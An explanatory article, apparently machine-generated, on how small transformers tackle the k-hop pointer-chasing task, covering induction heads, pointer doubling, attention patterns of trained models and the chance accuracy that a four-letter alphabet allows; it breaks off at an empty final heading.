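# How transformers beat chance on pointer-chasing tasks without the intended algorithm, and what their attention patterns can show

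## The pointer-chasing task and the algorithm a transformer could use

Pointer chasing is the task of following a chain of references. One entry in a list gives the location of a second, the second gives the location of a third, and the answer is whatever is at the end of the chain. Computer scientists have studied the task since the early 1980s, mainly to measure how much several parties must communicate when each sees only part of the list. It has since become a test problem for transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. Researchers like it because they know a correct procedure for solving it and can make it harder by lengthening the chain.

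Some transformers have too few layers to carry out that procedure but still answer correctly more often than chance. In the best-known case, from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), a four-layer model chose the right letter out of four 39% of the time after a chain of sixteen steps, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. To work out what such a model does instead, we first need to know how a transformer could follow the chain properly and what traces this would leave inside it.

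### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. The tokens here are single letters, whereas a language model uses words or pieces of words. The alphabet size s is the number of distinct letters that can appear, which is 4 in the main experiment. For each position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector of m numbers, where m is the embedding dimension, or width. This vector initially encodes the token and its position, and each layer then adds another vector to it. The number of layers is the depth.

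Information passes from one position to another only through attention heads. From the vector at each position, a head computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and an operation called softmax turns the scores for position i into weights:

A(i, j) = exp(query i · key j) / sum over all j′ of exp(query i · key j′)

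The weights for position i are positive and add up to 1. The head then averages all the value vectors, weighting the one from position j by A(i, j), and adds the result to the vector at position i. The attention matrix is the table of these weights for one head and one input, and its row i shows which positions the head takes information from when it updates position i. A head is decisive if it puts nearly all the weight in a row on one position, and indecisive if it spreads the weight out.

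These models also have a causal mask, which sets each position's attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax turns those scores into zero weights, so no position can read from later ones.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes moving information as the basic action of an attention head. The attention matrix determines which positions the head reads from, and the value vectors separately determine what it takes from them. Two heads with identical attention matrices can therefore move quite different information, which matters for the algorithm below.

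Besides attention, each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. In their theory, Sanford and colleagues replace the MLP with any function of a single position's vector, which makes the model more powerful than an ordinary transformer. Because computation within a position is unlimited, depth measures only the number of rounds in which positions exchange information.

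### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues gave their models a pointer-chasing task called k-hop. Each hop goes from the current token to the latest earlier occurrence of the same letter, then to the token right after it. The first hop starts at the last token of the sequence, and the answer is the letter reached after k hops.

Write X(i) for the token at position i. The formal definition is then

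find^1(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which X(j − 1) = X(i), or 0 if no such j exists

find^k(i) = find^1(find^(k−1)(i)) for k ≥ 2

The correct output is the token at position find^k(i). If the chain ends before k steps because a letter on it has no earlier occurrence, the pointer is 0 and the correct output is a special symbol called the null answer. The full task requires an output at every position i, and the causal mask restricts the model to the tokens up to that position.

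Sanford and colleagues use the string baebcabebdea as their example. The last of its twelve letters is a, which also occurs at positions 2 and 6. The later of these is position 6, so the first hop goes to position 7, and the 1-hop answer is the letter there, b. The latest b before position 7 is at position 4, so the second hop goes to position 5, and the 2-hop answer is c. The b at position 9 does not count because it comes after position 7. No c occurs before position 5, so the 3-hop answer is null.

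A hop moves to the left unless it starts at a letter that repeats the one just before it. This leftward movement is why chains run out. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same task with the string aabcbabca, in which the final a leads to b after one hop and to another a after two. The string opens with two a's. The latest earlier occurrence of the second a is the first a, and the token after that is the second a itself. Position 2 therefore points to itself, and a chain that arrived there would never leave. This cannot happen in the sequences on which Sanford and colleagues trained their models, because no letter in them directly follows itself.

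### One hop: the induction head

When k = 1, the task is to complete a pair of letters that has occurred before. If ab appeared earlier and the sequence now ends in a, the answer is b. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this in small language models and named them induction heads. They also found that these heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

The example string shows why. The score between positions 12 and 7 depends only on the vectors at those two positions. In the first layer, the vector at position 7 encodes a b and the number 7. It contains nothing about the a at position 6, so comparing the two vectors cannot show that position 7 comes right after an a. With two layers, the head in the first layer copies the preceding token into each position. Position 7 then holds both its own b and the a before it, and the head in the second layer can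 match the a at position 12 against that stored a. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer can do the task only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the input.

### Why k hops seem to need about k layers

Each later hop seems to need the result of the one before it. In the example, the second hop searches for an earlier b, but the information that b is the letter to search for is not available at position 12 until the first hop is complete. Adding heads to the same layer does not obviously help, because all heads in a layer compute from the same vectors and none can use what another has just retrieved. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention-only layer with k heads cannot solve the task for k + 1 hops.

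So a model that made its hops one after another would use the first layer to copy the preceding tokens and then one layer for each hop. It would need k + 1 layers, or 17 for 16 hops.

### Pointer doubling

A much shallower solution relies on the fact that a transformer runs the same computation at every position at once. After the second layer, every position holds its own 1-hop pointer. Position 12 points to position 7, and position 7 points to position 5. If a head at position 12 then reads from position 7 and copies the pointer stored there, position 12 gets its 2-hop pointer without searching for the letter b.

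The same step works again on the result. Two 2-hop pointers make a 4-hop pointer, two 4-hop pointers make an 8-hop pointer, and in general

find^(2j)(i) = find^j(find^j(i))

This is pointer doubling, which designers of parallel algorithms have used on linked lists since the 1970s. The table shows all the pointers for the example string, with 0 where the chain has ended.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
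|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| find^1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| find^2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| find^4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The e at position 11 has the longest chain, which runs through positions 9, 8, 4 and 2 one hop at a time. With doubling, position 11 first obtains the pointer to position 8, two hops away. By then, position 8 has its own 2-hop pointer, to position 2. One more read gives position 11 the 4-hop pointer to position 2, and the 4-hop answer is a. The method saves layers by doing extra work, much of it unnecessary, since most entries in the table don't contribute to this answer.

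Sanford and colleagues prove by construction that a transformer with a causal mask, one head per layer and constant width can solve the k-hop task in floor(log2 k) + 2 layers, where floor rounds down to a whole number.

1. In layer 1, each position i reads from position i − 1 and stores the token it finds there.
2. In layer 2, each position i reads from the latest position whose stored preceding token equals X(i). That position is find^1(i). The head copies its number and its token.
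3. In layer 3, each position i reads from find^1(i) and copies the 1-hop pointer stored there, along with the token to which that pointer leads. Position i now holds find^2(i).
4. Each later layer does the same with the newest pointer. Layer 4 reads from find^2(i) and produces find^4(i), layer 5 reads from find^4(i) and produces find^8(i), and so on.

"Constant width" means that the number of items a position has to store doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Each position stores its own token, the current pointer, the token at the end of that pointer, and a partial result that the proof uses when k is not a power of two. A pointer into a sequence of N positions takes about log2 N bits, or seven bits for 100 letters, so the theorem allows the model's numerical precision to grow with log N.

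The construction also needs heads that can attend to one specific position, and the proof shows that two numbers per query and key are enough for this. It places the N positions at equal angles around a circle. The key at position j is the point (cos(2πj/N), sin(2πj/N)), and the query at position i is the point for the target position t, to which its stored pointer leads. Their dot product is cos(2π(t − j)/N), which equals 1 when j is the target and is less than 1 everywhere else. With N = 100, the target's two neighbours still score about 0.998, but the model can multiply all scores by a large constant before the softmax. With a factor of 5,000, the gap of 0.00197 becomes almost 10, each neighbour receives a weight of about 0.00005, and about 99.99% of the weight lands on the target.

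Layer 2 requires a slightly different score because its head has to search by letter instead of following a stored number. Matching letters must score higher than mismatches, and the latest match must score highest. If nothing matches, the head puts its weight on an extra start token in front of the sequence and copies only zeros from it, which leads to the null answer.

Sixteen hops show the whole procedure. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so the formula gives 4 + 2 = 6 layers.

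| Layer | Position from which i reads | Newest item at i afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i − 1 | the preceding token |
| 2 | find^1(i) | find^1(i) |
| 3 | find^1(i) | find^2(i) |
| 4 | find^2(i) | find^4(i) |
| 5 | find^4(i) | find^8(i) |
| 6 | find^8(i) | find^16(i) and the answer |

The obvious order would need 17 layers. Each doubling of k adds one layer, so 32 hops take 7 layers and 1,024 hops take 12.

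The theorem states the formula for every k, but the recursion in the printed proof matches that layer count only when k is a power of two. At k = 3, the formula allows three layers, but three layers of this procedure reach only two hops. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down fixes this by adding a fourth layer, where position i can read from find^2(i) and copy the 1-hop pointer there to reach three hops.

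### What the attention matrices should look like

If a six-layer model solved the 16-hop task with this construction, each layer should contain a head that carries out that layer's step. In layer 1, that head should attend to the previous position. In layers 2 to 6, it should attend to find^1, find^1, find^2, find^4 and find^8, respectively. Real models usually have several heads per layer, and the others may do anything, or nothing useful.

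After layers 2 to 6, the model holds the pointers find^1, find^2, find^4, find^8 and find^16 respectively. From layer 3 onwards, each head reads from a position half as many hops away as the pointer it helps to produce. In layer 6, the head reads from the position eight hops back, where the model has already stored the letter eight hops further on. So no head in this list attends to find^16, the position of the answer, not even the head that delivers the answer. Elhage and colleagues described this separation between where a head reads and what it takes from there.

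When Sanford and colleagues compare trained models with their construction, they say that layer ℓ's attention matrix corresponds to find^(2^(ℓ−2)). This is correct for layer 2. From layer 3 onwards, find^(2^(ℓ−2)) is the pointer that the layer produces, while the attention matrix shows the position the layer reads from, which is one doubling earlier. The middle column of the table above gives the pattern to look for when checking a trained model against the proof.

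The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. One reason for caution is that *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes the two-hop version of the construction, which it calls a "double induction head", as a hypothetical mechanism contrary to the paper's observations in its own two-hop setting.

### Circuits and shortcuts

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the layer 1 head that copies the preceding token and the layer 2 head that matches against that copy form a circuit for one hop.

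The word "shortcut" has two different meanings in this literature. An exact shortcut is a correct algorithm that takes fewer sequential steps than the obvious one, such as pointer doubling. This usage comes from work on automata, simple machines that update an internal state with each symbol they receive. The obvious way for a transformer to simulate such a machine over T symbols uses T layers, one per update. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) defines a shortcut as a network that computes the same function with significantly smaller depth, and shows that logarithmic depth is enough if the network combines the updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Taken literally, the definition also includes a constant-depth network that has memorised a table of the output for every possible input. For strings of 100 letters over an alphabet of four, the table would have about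 1.6 × 10^60 entries. The paper excludes such cases by concentrating on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the problem's size.

A statistical shortcut is a rule that often gives the right answer on the training distribution without doing the intended computation. Suppose there are four letters and no letter ever follows itself. The answer after one hop is then never the starting letter, so a model can guess at random among the other three and, without looking anything up, be right one time in three instead of one in four.

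## What trained models did on the task

The theorem shows that six layers are enough for 16 hops, given suitable weights. To find out whether training leads to anything similar, Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers of several depths on random strings. They measured each model's error rate and compared some of the models' attention matrices with the pointers in their proof.

### The training set-up

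The models used the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but were far smaller. They had 2 to 6 layers, with either four heads per layer and width m = 128 or eight heads and m = 256. They ranged from about 413,000 parameters to about 4.8 million, few enough for Sanford and colleagues to run everything on a laptop.

Each input had 100 tokens. The first gave the number of hops, k, and the other 99 were letters from an alphabet of four. The first letter was random, and each later one was a random choice among the three letters that differed from the one before it. Because k could be anything from 0 to 16, a single model had to learn 17 versions of the task at once. (With k = 0 it only has to repeat the letter at each position.)

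In the main runs, the models received 32 new sequences at each of 100,000 training steps, or 3.2 million in total and about 188,000 for each k. There are about 2 × 10^47 possible strings of this kind, so a model could not do well by memorizing training strings.

Sanford and colleagues tested each model on 100 new sequences for every k. Their error rate is the share of wrong outputs among positions where the correct output is a letter. They left out positions where the correct output is null because these are common when k is large and would make the models look better than they are. In these strings, a hop moves back three positions on average, so 16 hops take up about 48 of the 99 letters and roughly half of the correct outputs are null. If those positions counted, a model could get about half the outputs right by always answering null.

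Leaving them out also has a drawback. A model that hasn't determined whether the chain has already ended may answer null, which counts as a mistake if the correct output is a letter. The 25% baseline assumes uniform guessing that always names a letter, so a model's accuracy can understate how well it would choose among the four letters if it had to choose one.

### Error rates by depth

The table gives the error rates, in percent, of the models with four heads per layer and m = 128.

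| Layers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 15 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 42 | 59 | 66 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 15 | 36 | 46 | 64 | 69 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 22 | 47 | 58 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 22 | 38 | 41 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

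With two layers, the model can do one hop and is wrong at least 10% of the time on anything longer. With three layers, its error stays below 1% for one and two hops. With four layers it does well up to about four hops, with five up to about eight, and with six on the whole range up to 16. So each extra layer roughly doubles the number of hops the model can learn, as expected from the construction.

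Sanford and colleagues describe a sharp transition at a depth of exactly floor(log2 k) + 2 for k hops, the formula in their theorem. Their numbers fit better if the logarithm is rounded up. The formula as stated implies that three layers should be enough for three hops, four for seven and five for 15, but the errors at those depths are 4.8%, 11% and 38%. Rounding up adds one layer in each case, and the errors fall to 0.5%, 1.7% and 3.5%. The recursion in their proof needs the same correction when k is not a power of two.

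The transition is also more gradual than "sharp" suggests. The five-layer model's error is 3.7% at eight hops, 10% at ten, 22% at twelve and 41% at sixteen, with no apparent point where a working method suddenly fails. At sixteen hops, the model has one layer fewer than the construction needs but is still right 59% of the time.

Performance depended on depth in the same way for the models with eight heads and m = 256. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer.

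### Attention in the six-layer model

The six-layer model gets 94% of the 16-hop answers right. It cannot be making one hop per layer, because that would take 17 layers. Its attention matrices ought therefore to show some way of combining hops.

Sanford and colleagues first plotted one head from each layer for a single input, and each head concentrated its attention sharply. The head in layer 1 attended to the preceding token, as in the construction, and the heads in layers 2 to 6 closely matched find^1, find^1, find^2, find^3 and find^8. The construction reads from the same pointers except in layer 5, where it reads from find^4. The agreement looks looser in the paper, which compares the heads with the pointers that each layer produces rather than those it reads from.

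Sanford and colleagues call the result "not conclusive" and note that the plots "apply to only a single model, a single task, and a single input". They then extended the comparison to all heads and to ten inputs for each k, and gave every head an alignment score for each pointer from find^1 to find^16. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the attention matrix matches that pointer's pattern. A head can get a low but nonzero score without following the pointer. For example, a head that always attends to the preceding token gets about 0.33 for find^1 because one hop in three lands there.

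The next table shows the pointer that each head matched best on the 16-hop task, with the score in brackets.

| Layer | Construction reads from | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i − 1 | find^1 (0.33) | find^1 (0.33) | find^1 (0.34) | find^1 (0.32) |
| 2 | find^1 | find^1 (0.24) | find^1 (0.88) | find^2 (0.22) | find^1 (0.92) |
| 3 | find^1 | find^1 (0.93) | find^1 (0.93) | find^1 (0.26) | find^1 (0.21) |
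| 4 | find^2 | find^1 (0.93) | find^2 (0.90) | find^1 (0.14) | find^3 (0.79) |
| 5 | find^4 | find^1 (0.93) | find^5 (0.81) | find^3 (0.89) | find^3 (0.90) |
| 6 | find^8 | find^8 (0.77) | find^9 (0.65) | find^5 (0.74) | find^7 (0.82) |

The heads reach further back in deeper layers, as they should if the model combines short pointers into longer ones. But the distances don't follow the powers of two. No head in layer 5 has find^4 as its best match, and the last layer has heads for five, seven and nine hops as well as eight.

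We can add up these reads to check whether they cover 16 hops. If position i reads from find^8(i) in layer 6, and that position read from its own find^3 in layer 5, then i receives information from 8 + 3 = 11 hops away. From layer 6 back to layer 2, the construction's reads add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 16. The five heads from the single-input plot add up to 8 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 15, so they cannot deliver the answer on their own. Replacing the find^2 head with the find^3 head in layer 4 gives 8 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 16, so the table contains at least one complete route to the answer, though it differs from the route in the proof.

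The construction also doesn't explain one step in that route. One head in layer 4 attends to the position three hops away, but following stored pointers can produce a pointer of at most two hops before that layer. The head might search for a matching letter, as the head in layer 2 does, but the attention matrix doesn't show how it finds its target.

How the heads change with k is better evidence that the model combines stored results. On the 14-, 15- and 16-hop tasks, head 1 in the last layer best matches find^6, find^7 and find^8, which always leaves eight hops. For k from 10 to 13, it best matches find^4, find^5, find^6 and find^7, which always leaves six. For k from 6 to 9, it leaves four. We would expect this pattern if the position the head reads from already held the answer for the remaining hops and the head adjusted its target to fit. Sanford and colleagues note similar switching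 in head 4 of the same layer, which acts as find^1, find^3, find^5 or find^7 depending on k.

Good evidence supports the general idea behind pointer doubling, that the model prepares results for several hops at many positions and then joins them. The evidence for the specific sequence of one, two, four and eight hops is weaker. All of the evidence is correlational, because Sanford and colleagues did not switch off any heads to see whether the answers changed.

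### Four layers and sixteen hops

The four-layer model has two fewer layers than the construction for 16 hops. On that task, the best-known case, its error is 61%, or 39% accuracy.

The paper also gives the error for this case as 32%, instead of 61%, beside a plot of the four-layer model's attention. The two numbers probably describe the same performance. About half of the correct outputs on this task are null, so dividing the same mistakes by all positions, including the null ones, turns 61% into roughly 31%. The same conversion turns the model's 22% error at eight hops into 17%, which matches the plot's figure for eight hops. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but 61% is the figure that matches its definition of the error.

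This four-layer model is useful to study because it solves shorter versions of the task, with an error of only 1.5% on four hops. It uses the same weights for the four-hop and longer versions, and only the first token of the input specifies which one to solve. The table compares each head's best match on the two versions.

| Layer and head | 4 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 2, head 1 | find^2 (0.19) | find^2 (0.22) |
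| 2, head 2 | find^1 (0.93) | find^1 (0.92) |
| 2, head 3 | find^1 (0.77) | find^1 (0.64) |
| 2, head 4 | find^1 (0.52) | find^1 (0.51) |
| 3, head 1 | find^2 (0.80) | find^2 (0.46) |
| 3, head 2 | find^1 (0.94) | find^1 (0.68) |
| 3, head 3 | find^1 (0.19) | find^5 (0.15) |
| 3, head 4 | find^1 (0.23) | find^2 (0.12) |
| 4, head 1 | find^3 (0.77) | find^5 (0.25) |
| 4, head 2 | find^2 (0.80) | find^8 (0.17) |
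| 4, head 3 | find^1 (0.93) | find^1 (0.61) |
| 4, head 4 | find^2 (0.87) | find^6 (0.31) |

On four hops, the heads' attention patterns are close to the construction. Heads in layers 2 and 3 match find^1, and two heads in layer 4 match find^2, so the reads can add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. On 16 hops, layer 2 finds the first hop almost as well as it does on four hops, but the matches are much weaker after that. Two heads in layers 3 and 4 keep a moderate score for find^1. No head scores above 0.31 for any pointer of more than two hops, while heads in the last layer of the six-layer model score 0.65 to 0.82.

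Sanford and colleagues call the deeper heads "indecisive" and see this as a visual explanation of why the model fails. To explain why it doesn't fail completely, they suggest that the models are wide enough (m = 128, compared with 100 positions) to store much of the sequence and leave part of the work to the MLP. They add that a small alphabet and random strings limit how far back a model needs to look.

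In a footnote to the section on attention, the authors restate the explanation more strongly. They attribute the above-chance accuracy to "inferential capabilities" that come from the high embedding dimension when the alphabet is small, and say that these do not require a pointer-chasing algorithm. They "suspect" that this inference also produces the "checkerboard" patterns in the attention plots, which appear to be alternating high and low scores. Head 2 in layer 4, for example, scores 0.16, 0.17 and 0.11 for six, eight and ten hops, but only 0.02 and 0.03 for seven and nine.

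Sanford and colleagues did not test any of this. They trained every model on a four-letter alphabet, with a width greater than the sequence length, so the experiment cannot show the effect of changing either condition. They also did not measure how accurate a predictor could be without pointer chasing, or identify the computation that produced the checkerboard.

Width and a small alphabet can't be the whole explanation, because the two-layer model has the same width and the same four letters but gets only 26% of the 16-hop answers right. Accuracy rises to 29% with three layers, 39% with four and 59% with five, so the four-layer model must be doing something that takes more than two layers.

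Another possibility is that the four-layer model follows the chain imprecisely, combining hops but losing accuracy along the way. Head 2 in its last layer best matches find^8, as does the first head in the six-layer model's last layer, but with a score of 0.17 compared with 0.77 for the six-layer model. The four-layer model might instead use some other regularity that happens to favour the same positions, and the published scores are compatible with both explanations.

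### Training on a limited number of sequences

In the main runs, Sanford and colleagues used a practically unlimited supply of new sequences. They also trained the narrower models on fixed sets of 3,000 and 1,000 sequences, reused throughout training. These sets contain only about 176 and 59 sequences for each k, although every sequence provides a correct output at each position.

Models trained on 3,000 sequences did almost as well on new strings as those from the main runs. Most models trained on 1,000 fitted the training set but did badly on new strings, especially for large k. Depth still mattered on shorter chains. On the 3-hop task, the six-layer model had a far lower error than the four-layer model, even though four layers had been enough to reach 0.5% error in the main runs.

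The attention scores suggest why the four-layer model did relatively well on two hops but poorly on three. Strong matches with find^1, a single hop, appear only in its layers 3 and 4, with scores between 0.85 and 0.88, so it has enough layers for two successive hops but not for three. In the six-layer model, the first three layers have no strong match with any pointer, but layers 4, 5 and 6 each contain at least two heads with scores between 0.90 and 0.93 for find^1. Those three layers could each make one hop, which together would give the 3-hop answer.

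Sanford and colleagues conclude that neither model learned pointer doubling, but three hops are too few to show much difference between doubling and single hops. Once a position has its 2-hop pointer, it can reach the third hop by reading from find^2 and copying a 1-hop pointer, or by reading from find^1 and copying a 2-hop pointer. Both take the same number of layers. The six-layer model appears to do the second, but we can't tell from this whether it would have kept making single hops in a longer chain. Its poor results for large k suggest that it had no reliable method for long chains.

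These runs show that the same architecture can learn different attention patterns from different amounts of data. In the main runs, the six-layer model matched find^1 strongly from layer 2 onwards and had heads for much longer pointers by the end. When trained on 1,000 sequences, it started the chain two layers later and, on three hops, mostly repeated the same step.

### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

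*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) provides some evidence on whether these results depend on the set-up. It used a closely related task with 32 hops, sequences of 256 tokens and again an alphabet of four. Its models received a training signal only for the final answer, rather than for every position. An ordinary six-layer transformer reached 61.3% accuracy on the test set, and a single-layer one reached 46.8%.

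The one-layer result is surprising because even one hop normally takes two layers. The model's accuracy is further above 25% than that of the four-layer model in the 2024 experiment, even though its chain was twice as long. The accuracies aren't directly comparable, though. A special program constructed the sequences, and if it built them to guarantee a long chain, they may contain regularities that random strings lack. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The paper found that looped models, which pass the sequence through the same layers several times, clearly outperformed the shallow ones on this task. It adds another case of shallow transformers beating uniform guessing, but makes no claim about the mechanism in either kind of model.

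Short chains seem to be easy to learn in other set-ups too. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for fully trained transformers on each task from one to four hops. Reducing the three-layer model for two hops to its attention layers alone lowered accuracy to 51.8%. MLPs can therefore be essential even when a model has enough layers for the chain, and the attention matrices do not show what the MLPs compute.

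The models in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* did not show the construction's double induction head, but their task was to link a starting entity to a final one through an intermediate entity, not to follow repeated letters in a random string. The result therefore doesn't contradict the six-layer model's attention scores, but it means those scores may not carry over to other chain-following tasks.

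## How a small alphabet makes the answer guessable

Sanford and colleagues attribute part of their shallow models' success to the four-letter alphabet, but they don't calculate how much it helps. The probabilities in this section, which no study has reported, are calculated from the definition of the task and the way the strings were sampled. Except where null answers are discussed, the calculation assumes the string extends forever to the left, so that no chain runs out.

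### The chance level

Published figures for the accuracy of random guessing differ. Sanford and colleagues compare their results with uniform guessing among four letters, which implies 25%. *Fixed Universal Transformers*, which used the same kind of strings, gives 20%, presumably because it counts the null answer as a fifth option. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) gives "at least 25%" for its own four-letter version.

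For one hop, chance differs from all of these figures. No letter follows itself, so the answer is never the starting letter, and chance is 1/(s − 1) for an alphabet of s letters. That is 33% for four letters and 4% for 26.

### Repeating the starting letter after two hops

If the starting letter is *a* and the 1-hop answer is *b*, the first hop goes to a *b* that comes right after an earlier *a*. The second hop goes to the latest *b* before that earlier *a*, and the 2-hop answer is the letter right after that *b*.

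The answer is often *a* again. If the string contains *bab* and the first hop lands on the second *b*, the previous *b* is two positions to the left, and the letter after it is *a*. To find the total probability that the answer is *a*, we walk left from the earlier *a* until we meet a *b*. At each step, the next letter is equally likely to be any of the *s* − 1 letters other than the one we just passed.

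Let p be the probability that the letter just after that b is a when the walk is at an a. Let q be the same probability when the walk is at some third letter, such as c. From a, the next letter to the left is b with probability 1/(s − 1), in which case the answer is a. Otherwise it is a third letter:

p = 1/(s − 1) + q(s − 2)/(s − 1)

From a third letter, meeting b straight away makes that third letter the answer, which contributes nothing. The walk can also return to a or move to a different third letter:

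q = p/(s − 1) + q(s − 3)/(s − 1)

Substituting q = p/2 from the second equation into the first gives p = 2/s. So a model that always repeats the starting letter is right on 50% of two-hop questions when s = 4 and on 8% when s = 26, twice the rate of uniform guessing in both cases. Of the other letters, b is never the answer, and each of the rest is the answer with probability 1/s.

Some results in *Fixed Universal Transformers* seem to come from this rule. In several of its models, training changed only the vectors that encode the input and decode the output, while the layers' weights stayed fixed. With attention alone, two such three-layer models scored 33.2% and 30.5% on two hops. Adding residual connections, which carry each position's vector forward past the attention heads, raised the scores to 53.8% and 54.3%. These connections make the starting letter directly available at the output,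 so it becomes easy to repeat. Adding MLPs as well barely changed the scores, which were then 54.6% and 54.1%.

Null answers could explain why these scores are slightly above 50%. In strings of about 98 letters, roughly seven positions have no 2-hop answer. A model that recognised those positions and repeated the starting letter everywhere else would score about 54%. The paper doesn't test whether its models follow this rule or specify whether its accuracy includes null answers, so the match could be a coincidence. Repeating the starting letter also can't explain the paper's three-hop results, where comparable models without layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector) scored between 43.9% and 57.5%.

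### Longer chains

The same reasoning applies to every later hop, because each hop depends only on letters further to the left. If the last two letters on the chain were a and then b, the next letter is a with probability 2/s, is never b, and is each other letter with probability 1/s.

Write r(k) for the probability that the k-hop answer is the starting letter. The answer after k + 1 hops can be the starting letter in two ways. Either the chain was at the starting letter two hops earlier and returns to it, or it was at other letters for the last two hops and now moves to the starting letter:

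r(k + 1) = (2/s) r(k − 1) + (1/s)(1 − r(k) − r(k − 1))

For s = 4, this becomes simpler if we write d(k) for the difference between r(k) and 25%:

d(k + 1) = d(k − 1)/4 − d(k)/4, with d(1) = −0.25 and d(2) = 0.25

The next table gives the results in percent. The last column shows the best accuracy a predictor can reach if it sees only the starting letter. Its best strategy is to repeat that letter when the number of hops is even and to name any other letter when the number is odd.

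| Hops | Answer is the starting letter | Best guess from the starting letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| 8 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The probability alternates between odd and even hops because the chain tends to return to the letter it visited two hops earlier but can never stay on the same letter. Each hop reverses the sign of the deviation and, after the first few, shrinks it to a little under two-thirds of its previous size. After 16 hops, the deviation is 0.04 percentage points.

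The starting letter therefore cannot explain the four-layer model's 39% accuracy on 16 hops. It also doesn't explain much of the two-layer model's accuracy on short chains, which is 58% on four hops and 34% on eight. The best guesses from the starting letter are right 34.4% and 26.5% of the time on those chains.

Reading one more letter helps only when the number of hops is odd. The letter just before the starting letter is the 1-hop answer half the time, for the same reason that the starting letter is the 2-hop answer half the time. Using it raises the accuracy of the best guess from 33.3% to 50% on one hop and from 29.2% to 34.4% on three, but this advantage also disappears in long chains.

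Guessing becomes more useful if a model can follow part of the chain. A model that reliably completed 14 of the 16 hops and then repeated the letter it had reached would be right 50% of the time. If it stopped after 12 hops instead, it would be right 34.4% of the time. An accuracy of 39% lies between the two, but a model could also reach it by solving 19% of the chains completely and guessing uniformly on the rest, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

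The alternation also means that miscounting has uneven effects. A model that follows the right chain but stops one hop early always gives the wrong letter, whereas one that stops two hops early is right half the time. (The same alternation can affect the scores that compare attention matrices with pointers.)

### How far back the answer lies

Sanford and colleagues also suggest that a small alphabet and random strings limit how far back a model needs to look. The distribution of hop lengths shows how tight this limit is.

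From any starting letter, the letter immediately to the left is always different. Each letter further left matches the starting letter with probability 1/(s − 1), until the first match. The hop ends one position to the right of that match, so the distance it covers equals the number of letters that had a chance to match. This distance follows a geometric distribution:

probability of moving back n positions = (1/(s − 1)) × ((s − 2)/(s − 1))^(n − 1)

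The length of a hop has mean s − 1 and variance (s − 1)(s − 2), where s is the number of letters in the alphabet. With four letters, a hop goes back three positions on average. It goes back one position a third of the time and two positions 22% of the time.

Successive hops have independent lengths, so their means and variances add. Sixteen hops cover 16 × 3 = 48 positions on average, with a variance of 16 × 6 = 96 and a standard deviation of 9.8. About 95% of chains end between 28 and 68 positions back.

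A model can therefore ignore more than half of a 99-letter string when looking for the 16-hop answer from the end. But the rest still contains about ten copies of each letter. Even the most likely distance is correct only about 4% of the time, so always reading from the same distance would gain very little.

Guessing the most common letter in the window works better, because the letters are never perfectly balanced and the most common one is somewhat more likely to be the answer. If we weight each position by the probability that the chain ends there and approximate the counts with a normal distribution, this guess is right about 31% of the time. Counting letters this way would be a natural computation for an attention head that averages over many positions.

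To compare this estimate with the trained models, we have to include null answers again. A model that cannot tell whether the chain has ended does best to answer null wherever null is the most likely output. If it otherwise guesses uniformly among the letters, it should answer null for roughly the first 57 letters of the string, where the chain has less than an 80% chance of lasting 16 hops. Almost a fifth of the positions whose correct output is a letter are in that stretch, so the model would score about 20% on Sanford and colleagues' measure, instead of the 25% it would score by always naming a letter.

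The same correction lowers the 31% for letter counting to about 26%, the same as the two-layer model's accuracy on 16 hops. That model may have learned something like letter counting, but the estimate is rough and nobody has looked for the rule inside the model. The four-layer model's 39% is 13 points above the corrected estimate. Its vectors may be wide enough to store much of the window, but storing the letters isn't enough to identify the answer.

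### Why the chains never merge

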